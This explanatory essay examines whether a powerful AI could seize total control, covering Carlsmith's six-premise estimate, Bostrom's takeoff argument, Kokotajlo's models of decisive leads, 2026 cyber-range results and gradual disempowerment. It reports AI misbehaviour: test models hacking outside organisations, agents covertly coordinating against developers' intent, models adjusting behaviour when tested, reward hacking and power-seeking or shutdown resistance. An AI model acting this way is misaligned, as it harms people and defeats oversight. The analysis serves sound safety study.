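# Could a powerful AI gain total control? Goals, training and oversight

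## What the claim of total control says

Some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could take control of the world and keep it. In its strongest form, the argument is that people will soon build machines that plan, invent, persuade and fight better than any human can. Such a machine will pursue some goal, and that goal will differ from the one its makers intended. Control over people and resources would help it reach that goal, so it will take control. After that, nobody will be able to correct it or switch it off.

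The argument consists of four claims: that a system could take control, that it would choose to, that its goals would be wrong, and that nobody could stop it. Misalignment, the usual word for wrong goals, means that a system has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend and would not want. Whether anybody could stop the system depends on oversight and corrigibility. Oversight means that people, or tools they trust, check what the system does and can stop or change it. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without undermining them.

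The four do not always occur together. A system able to seize control might never try, and a badly misaligned one might be too weak to matter. Evidence about one also reveals little about the others. If a model breaks into a company's network during a test, its developers learn something about its abilities but rather little about what it would do without restrictions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, separates ability from choice in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, taking ten actions for every one that humans take. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he treats whether it would choose to as the key question.

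"Choose" and "want" are shorthand here. The argument requires only a system that picks actions because they make some outcome more likely, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness.

### Advantage, takeover and disempowerment

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals large enough to let its holder completely dominate the world. Pablo's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, in an online reference for the effective altruism movement, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the idea. The entry adds that whether a technology gives such a lead depends on the period, since one sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An agent can have this kind of lead without using it.

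In a takeover, an AI system, or many acting together, would seize control that people could not take back. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, described this possibility in a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026. As Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*, Christiano described AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. In his scenario, anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

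Disempowerment, the broadest of these terms, means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future. It can happen suddenly, or gradually, as people might hand over one decision after another until they no longer made any important ones, without an AI ever seizing power. It need not involve extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he considers the end of human self-determination terrible even if everyone survived.

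The claim of total control, as most of its defenders argue it, is about an AI that holds power itself. A dictator or a company with an obedient AI might gain the same decisive lead, but the system would then be doing what its operators asked. Amodei lists this danger separately from the danger of AI acting on its own account. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press report, similarly distinguishes an AI that controls people from an AI in the hands of a rogue state or other bad actors. Making a system more obedient reduces the danger that it will take power itself, but does not, on its own, reduce the danger from the people who give it orders.

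### From a chess robot to six premises

Veiga notes that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and that Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, gave a similar warning within a decade. The modern argument starts with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The basic AI drives* that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a published transcript, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so a capable enough robot would resist being switched off. It would also copy itself to other machines and acquire resources. Researchers now use the term "shutdown problem" for the task of designing a competent agent that shuts down when told to and does not interfere with the instruction. Omohundro described these drives as tendencies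 that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he did not regard the outcome as fixed.

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) turned this into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a clever enough machine would work out what is right and do it. This is a claim about what is possible in principle, and intelligence and good goals may or may not tend to go together in practice. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few means, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal.

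Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the argument the form that most later critics have used. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a version that did not depend on a sudden leap in AI ability or on one system coming to dominate all the others. He set a deadline of 2070 and split the argument into six premises. In ordinary words they are:

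1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (science, strategy, hacking, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building such systems so that they will not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
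4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the future open to humanity.

Premise 3 matches the statement about wrong goals, and premise 4 matches the one about what systems with such goals would do. Premise 5 covers the other two statements, about the systems' ability and the failure to stop them.

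Carlsmith then gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Probabilities of this kind are conditional, and multiplying them gives the chance that the whole chain holds:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

His figures were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. In 2023 the forecasting firm Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists their figures beside his own. The running products in the table show the probability left after each step.

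| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. It disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
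| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Up to premise 3, the superforecasters were twice as worried as Carlsmith. They disagreed with him about what happens once misaligned systems are in use, and most of all about whether a very costly failure would grow into a total one. Carlsmith expected warning signs and some successful correction. He also expected less careful developers to press ahead, partly because making a system safer reduces its performance, a loss known as the safety tax. Some of the gap on the last premise, as he pointed out, is a disagreement about ethics, which forecasting skill does not settle.

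Multiplying the premises' probabilities may not give a reliable answer. When the superforecasters gave a single figure for the whole argument, they said 1%, five times what their own premises imply. Critics call this problem the multiple-stage fallacy: people hesitate to give any one step a very high probability and struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so each added step biases the answer downward. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, objects in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the framing leads readers to ask whether some particular system will disempower humanity. In his view, the safer world is one where no actor deploys such a system, which is a much more demanding condition. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but he had adjusted his numbers to make the results agree and did not treat the check as strong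 evidence. His lowest and highest plausible inputs gave answers of about 1% and about 40%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. In late 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy the future of the human species, without the 2070 deadline. Some of this rise can be explained without a change in his views on alignment. Treating the first two premises as certain today, and keeping his other 2021 figures, gives about 10%. The same change to the superforecasters' figures gives about 0.3%, so the arrival of powerful systems does not by itself close the gap between his estimate and theirs.

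### Where a system's goal comes from

Omohundro's chess robot had a goal that its designers wrote down, but today's leading systems have no line of code that specifies their goals. Each is built around a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights, and developers shape its behaviour by adjusting those numbers over several stages of training.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, and after every prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true continuation slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Midtraining is a late part of base-model training in which developers use selected data, such as more mathematics and code, or documents they want to give more weight. By this point the model has been trained on many stories and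 arguments about how AIs behave. Its alignment prior is the mix of good and bad behaviour it predicts from an AI character before any further training.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or agent. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and reward the kind these judges prefer, a method Christiano helped invent. They set tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass a test, and strengthen whatever behaviour led to success. Judges can reward only what they can assess, so researchers also work on scalable oversight, methods meant to let weaker judges check the work of more capable systems. Finally, developers connect the model to software that runs commands, browses the web and returns the results, so it can work on a task for hours as an agent.

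Goal specification is how developers state what a system should aim at, through rewards, instructions, examples and written principles. None of these installs a goal directly. Developers may reward something measurable that can differ from what they wanted (reward misspecification), and the model may then score well by exploiting a flaw in the reward or test instead of doing the task (reward hacking). Even with the right reward, a model can learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training situations but not in new ones (goal misgeneralisation).

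Amodei compares the process to "growing" something rather than building it. On his account, models learn a wide range of humanlike characters in pretraining, and post-training mostly selects among them instead of creating a new goal. If so, the single-minded optimiser of the early arguments describes current systems poorly. They may still be unsafe, because a character drawn from fiction about rebellious machines could also be dangerous. Developers cannot inspect a model directly to see which character it has, so they have to infer it from behaviour. But *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning in Toronto that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

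### The range of opinion in 2026

Experts have no agreed estimate of the risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Veiga cites, called its likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". The report found early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. That finding may already be out of date. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their models had hacked into outside organisations during tests, although people had switched off some of the safeguards.

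The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, holds the bleakest prominent view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stop at human level, that a superintelligence (an AI well beyond humans in every field) will very probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be wrong. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, but thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent that.

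Christiano's forecast also depends on what people do. He opened his first Toronto lecture, on 9 November 2026, by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He puts the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hopes that governments will slow it down. A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and higher if developers rush. He also gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. These are personal judgements, and the 10% indicates only an order of magnitude. They carry weight partly because Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, later headed safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and has just joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking as a private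 citizen.

Amodei rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He thinks the pessimists have mistaken a loose argument about incentives for a proof, and that people who do not work with these systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about them turn out to be false. He still calls misalignment a real risk, because training produces many strange behaviours, some of which will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. Veiga reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

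The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He grants that power is useful for many goals and that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, for example by caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. But he finds no good argument in the literature that such systems would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things as well. He concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong claim, though some risk may remain. His objection applies most strongly to MIRI's argument and to Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, which rely heavily on the usefulness of power. It has less force against Amodei, whose worry does not require the system to seek power.

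## Whether one system could gain decisive control

Whether an AI system could take control of the world is a separate question from whether any system would try. The best-known argument that one could, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, has four steps. The system improves quickly, gains a large lead over every rival as a result, converts that lead into power over people and physical things, and uses that power to keep anyone else from catching up. If any step fails, the system may still be dangerous, but it will not have total control.

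### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Bostrom calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and a slow one lasts many years or decades. He thought a slow takeoff was less likely because at some point (the "crossover") the system would do most of the work of improving itself. Each improvement after that would make the system better at research, so it would find the next one sooner.

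The speed of the takeoff determines how many projects go through it together. The leader will probably finish a takeoff that lasts a week before anybody else has begun, while several projects will be at similar stages throughout one that lasts decades. To see how far ahead a leader usually is, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century. The second country was about one month behind the first in putting a person in space, and about 49 months behind in building an atomic bomb. Gaps of this size are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

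A takeoff of intermediate length is harder to judge. Bostrom imagines one that lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. If the leading project starts six months before its nearest rival, it finishes in month 12, and the rival reaches the crossover in month 15. A six-month lead therefore means that, for a while, one project has a superintelligence while the other has a system much closer to a human researcher.

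Rivals can narrow a leader's advantage by copying its work, spying on it or hiring away its staff. Bostrom thinks an AI would be less vulnerable to this than a human organisation, because its parts need not have interests of their own that would lead them to sell secrets or leave for a competitor.

He lists six skills that a system could use to turn a lead into power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and earning money. For example, it could gain more computers by hacking and use money to buy people's services. A system wouldn't need all six at the start, since one that was good enough at AI research could use it to acquire the others.

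The last step is to make the lead permanent. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent intellectuals wanted it to preserve that monopoly by threatening or launching a first strike. It instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, which Stalin rejected, and the monopoly ended. Bostrom points out that human groups also have trouble seizing power because the conspirators must fear one another, while a unified AI would not have this problem.

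Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* turns this last step into a usable test. An actor has a decisive advantage if it can, on its own, stop all others from developing stronger technology than it has while it continues to develop its own. Pimpale also requires that the actor plausibly have the will to do so, which is a matter of motive. This standard is demanding, since an AI could devastate a country, or even destroy itself along with much of humanity, without meeting it.

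### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose that capability, on some measure, doubles every *d* months, and that one project is *L* months ahead of the next. The leader's capability divided by its rival's is then

2^(L/d)

For a lead of six months this gives:

| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Leader's capability ÷ rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 3.6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
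| 1 month | 6 | 64 |

The middle row uses a measured rate, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, a rival six months behind would reach about eight and a half hours. The one-month row is hypothetical and represents the kind of acceleration Bostrom expected after the crossover.

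These ratios compare capability, and nobody has a formula for converting capability into power. A system that can finish a programming task three times as long isn't three times as likely to win a war.

Power also depends on what each side already owns. A crude model treats power as capability multiplied by resources. If the leading project controlled a thousandth of the world's resources, then even with a 64-fold advantage in capability it would have only about 6% as much power as everyone else combined. But the model could understate the danger, because some abilities matter only past a threshold. A modest technical lead that let one country locate all of another's missile submarines would change the balance between them far more than its size suggests. The model can therefore be used to tell when a lead is growing, but not when it has become decisive.

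### Kokotajlo's argument for a slow takeoff

By 2019 many researchers had come to doubt that any takeoff would be fast. Paul Christiano expected something "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with many companies and countries advancing together. Others inferred that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture but argued that one project could still get that far ahead.

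Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910, and that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years before. No country ever had a 30-year lead, because the great powers kept pace with one another. But if progress ran 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years would be enough. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common in technology.

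Critics objected that to pull so far ahead, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which each project either publishes its discoveries or keeps them secret. The leader can use everything that others publish as well as its own secrets, so it can stay ahead while producing only a small share of all discoveries. He also assumed that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, since the spies and their targets would still be people. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

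One of his conversions makes the case look stronger than it is. In the scenario near the end, he equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he needs.

Kokotajlo later acknowledged a more serious mistake, which was confusing a lead measured in secret discoveries with one measured in time. Suppose a project has 60 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival makes 10 a month. The project is six months ahead. If the rival speeds up to 100 a month, the same 60 discoveries put the project only 18 days ahead. To stay six months ahead, it would have to keep ten times as many discoveries secret.

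He explained the point with two cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows and the gap remains three seconds. But if nine-tenths of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, which represents published research, the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. In the table above, the six-month lead is half a doubling when the doubling time is twelve months. If progress speeds up for everyone and the lead stays at half a doubling, the lead in time shrinks to 1.8 months when the doubling time is 3.6 months and to two weeks when it is one month, and the ratio never rises above 1.4.

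Kokotajlo concluded that where many projects share in the progress, a strong automatic force works against decisive leads, nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for decisive control if someone could keep it, and that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably keep such a lead. A reader suggested that domination might depend on the number of secret discoveries instead of months, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be the better model. Under either model, the size of the lead depends on how much progress the leader makes on its own and does not share.

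### Whether leads are growing in 2026

Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Whatever its motive, the redaction is a small example of the hoarding that Kokotajlo described.

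Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), an article in *Decrypt*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. Google attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that *The News International* covered in late November, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

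If both reports are right, and one company is accelerating while another is not, the gap between them could grow quickly. Two companies that start level, one doubling its capability every 3.6 months and the other every 7.2, would differ by a factor of 3.2 after a year and 10 after two. But METR and Google measured different things, so this is only an illustration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer and that AI is starting to help build its successors across the industry. If he is right, part of the acceleration is shared by all the companies.

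In internal evaluations in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the best models. In a later comparison, it found smaller gaps, despite rapid progress in the best models up to February 2026. It warned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that followed. Comparing released models also does not show how far ahead a company's unreleased systems are, which would matter most to a project trying to get far ahead of its rivals.

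### From a lead to power over the world

A common objection to the third step is that an AI has no body. Amodei answers that it could take over existing machines (such as self-driving cars), speed up robotics research, or build its own robots. He adds that it might not need robots, since people already do a lot of work for others they have never met. This is a good reply to the claim that software can't affect the physical world, but it is less complete as an account of lasting control. An AI depends on power stations and chip factories, so it would need either the continued cooperation of the people who run them or enough robots to replace those people.

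Physical processes also take time. Pimpale notes that a new weapon may need costly experiments as well as clever design, may be hard to fit into existing forces, and may fail outside the laboratory. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, three for design and seven for building and testing. An AI that completed the design instantly would still need seven years. Better simulation might remove some tests, and a system with many factories could run more at once, but faster thinking alone can shorten the project only so far. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report a related doubt in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

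Nuclear weapons are a particular obstacle, because a country that has lost almost everything else can still retaliate. Pimpale argues that deterrence depends on conditions that an attacker could try to undermine. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to strike back, enough of their weapons must survive, and retaliation must destroy something the attacker values. Some analysts fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile defence without gaps. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence. Threatening what the attacker values might be hardest against an AI acting for itself, since it has no cities or population to lose, although it would still need data centres and electricity.

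A government that believes another country is close to a decisive advantage has a strong reason to sabotage that country's AI project by hacking or bombing its data centres, which are hard to protect. This makes domination less likely but increases the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues point out that states could be quick to use their weapons in a crisis if they believe a first strike is coming, even if they are mistaken.

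All this gives a would-be ruler a reason for secrecy. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when others know about them, from covert ones, which others could neutralise if they found out. Nuclear weapons are public, and threatening to use them can force an opponent to back down. A hidden swarm of drones is useful only until the government hears of it. An AI with no state behind it would probably have to rely on covert capabilities, so it would have to prepare them in secret for a long time and then use them rather than just threaten to. The slower the takeoff, the longer it would need to remain undetected.

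### What current systems can break into

Hacking avoids many of these obstacles because it requires little more than computers. It is also the skill on Bostrom's list for which there is now direct evidence of rapid change.

The AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

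On 1 December the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved this range without human help in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

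The conditions favoured the models because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. So the result shows that these models can find their own way through a hardened network when nobody responds. A real defender might spot the intrusion, cut off the affected machines and restore them from backups.

Tests on real products show more modest results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests that gave models concrete attack goals against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, which Irregular calls Elite.

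OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as Critical if the model can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that preliminary results were too strong for it to rule out the Critical level.

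These abilities are growing faster than the institute expected. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. Models may therefore soon overcome limits seen in this year's tests, such as their failure on Elite challenges.

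This trend underlies Amodei's September warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He was reacting to an OpenAI test in July that got out of control, in which hundreds of agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei imagines a more capable but equally misaligned swarm building a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He estimates that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects the scale to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

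Amodei gives no probability, and the damage he describes is below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Controlling the internet would also not amount to controlling the world, because people could still disconnect machines, at enormous cost, and not all armies and power stations depend on the public internet. But a botnet of that size could give an AI computing power that no company or government could easily switch off, which would help with several of the earlier steps. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, largely agreed with the essay. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya dismissed it as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules he proposes, which is a reason to look for independent evidence. The cyber-range results provide some evidence for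 the trend in hacking ability, but none for the date.

### Whether rival AIs would keep one another in check

Even a very capable system might face others nearly as capable. Human societies mostly prevent takeovers because anyone who tries to seize power meets resistance from people with similar abilities. On this view, the world's defence against one dangerous AI would be the other AIs, working for companies and governments with strong reasons to stop it.

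Whether such rivals exist at the critical moment depends partly on timing. The draft paper *The polarity problem* compares how quickly the first power-seeking general AI gains power with the delay before the second appears. If the first gains power quickly enough, it can suppress later systems before they can defend themselves. Kokotajlo considered a different defence, in which trailing projects pool their research against the leader. He expected this to be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He also said that a successful coalition would count as another project. This is true by his definition but gives up much of the original claim, because domination by a coalition of most of the world's governments is hardly the outcome that people fear.

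Amodei accepts that there may be many systems but doubts that they would balance one another. AI companies use similar training methods, which could fail in all of their systems at once, and most systems might even be derived from a few base models. For example, suppose five systems each have a 10% chance of being badly misaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If half of each system's risk instead comes from a 5% chance of a flaw in a method they all share, the chance that all five fail is at least 5%, or about 5,000 times higher, although each system's own risk is still 10%.

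This is a strong objection to counting each AI system as a separate safeguard, but it does not show that the systems would cooperate. Two systems with the same flaw might each try to gain resources at the other's expense, as two equally greedy people might. Cooperation is easier to imagine between copies of one model. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that, in the Hugging Face case, METR found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

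Amodei also argues that a few misaligned systems could win if attack is easier than defence. For example, a single engineered disease might spread faster than any number of friendly AIs could make and distribute a vaccine. A balance of power therefore protects people best when defenders have time to respond and the opposing systems come from different sources. Neither condition is certain, and the second becomes less likely when companies copy one another's methods.

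### Losing control without a seizure

Kokotajlo eventually shifted his focus from decisive leads to points of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome. Such a point can be reached without a single winner. Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes how this might happen, starting from reward misspecification. For example, it is easier to train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. In this scenario, as AI systems manage more of society, the measured quantities improve, but people understand less of what is happening and gradually lose the ability to change course.

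Christiano also described a more abrupt ending. Some systems might learn to seek influence because it helped them do well in training, and they would behave well for as long as that served them. A war, natural disaster or other shock might then cause several to fail at once, which would change the situation for the rest and lead them to misbehave too. He called this a correlated automation failure. It doesn't require any single system to be ahead of the others, or anyone to plan the shock.

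*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever sought power. It says that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions lose a practical reason to respond to what people want. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' consent, as some oil-rich states do today. The effects can also spread from one area to another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.

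People could keep their votes and property even if their work were no longer needed. Retired people do little paid work but have considerable political influence, so a group can be well protected without being economically useful. But their governments still rely on a working population, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Nobody knows how well voting and ownership would work if governments no longer relied on people in these ways.

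The main question is whether people would notice the change and agree to limit it while they still could. Each step would probably look sensible to those who took it, and a company or country that held back might lose to one that did not. A balance of power among AI systems would offer little protection against this, and competition between their owners could speed it up.

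## Why many goals give a reason to seek power

An AI able to take control of the world would still need a reason to do it. The usual answer is that control would help it achieve almost any goal. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, certain things would make an agent more likely to succeed across many different goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) suggests that most of these, and perhaps all, are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

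Bostrom's statement combines two claims, that power would help with many goals and that agents with those goals will pursue it. Thorstad separates them, and so does another philosopher, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on the time and resources it would take, the chance of success, and what else the agent could do. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to gather resources or improve its own mind, the milk would arrive later.

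Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power with far fewer drawbacks than a person would face. Gallow answers that what counts as a drawback depends on what an agent wants, so nobody can judge the drawbacks for a system without knowing what it wants. This is right about harm to other people, which is a drawback only for an agent that cares about it, but less convincing about the risk of failure, which depends largely on ability.

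Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The formal work mostly settles this by assuming that an agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

### States with more options

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built an early mathematical model of an agent that gathers resources. As Tarsney describes it, the agent's world consists of separate regions, and fixed rules determine how the resources it puts into each region produce more. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted a result that covered many more environments.

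They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions, and each action leads from one state to others with known probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.35. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that the agent can get starting from that state.

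Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they average the optimal value over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The factor in front turns a total over a long future into something like an average per step, which stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

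A small example shows how the measure works. An agent can either shut down and stay off for ever, or carry on to a junction with three exits. Each exit leads to an end state that the agent can never leave. Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

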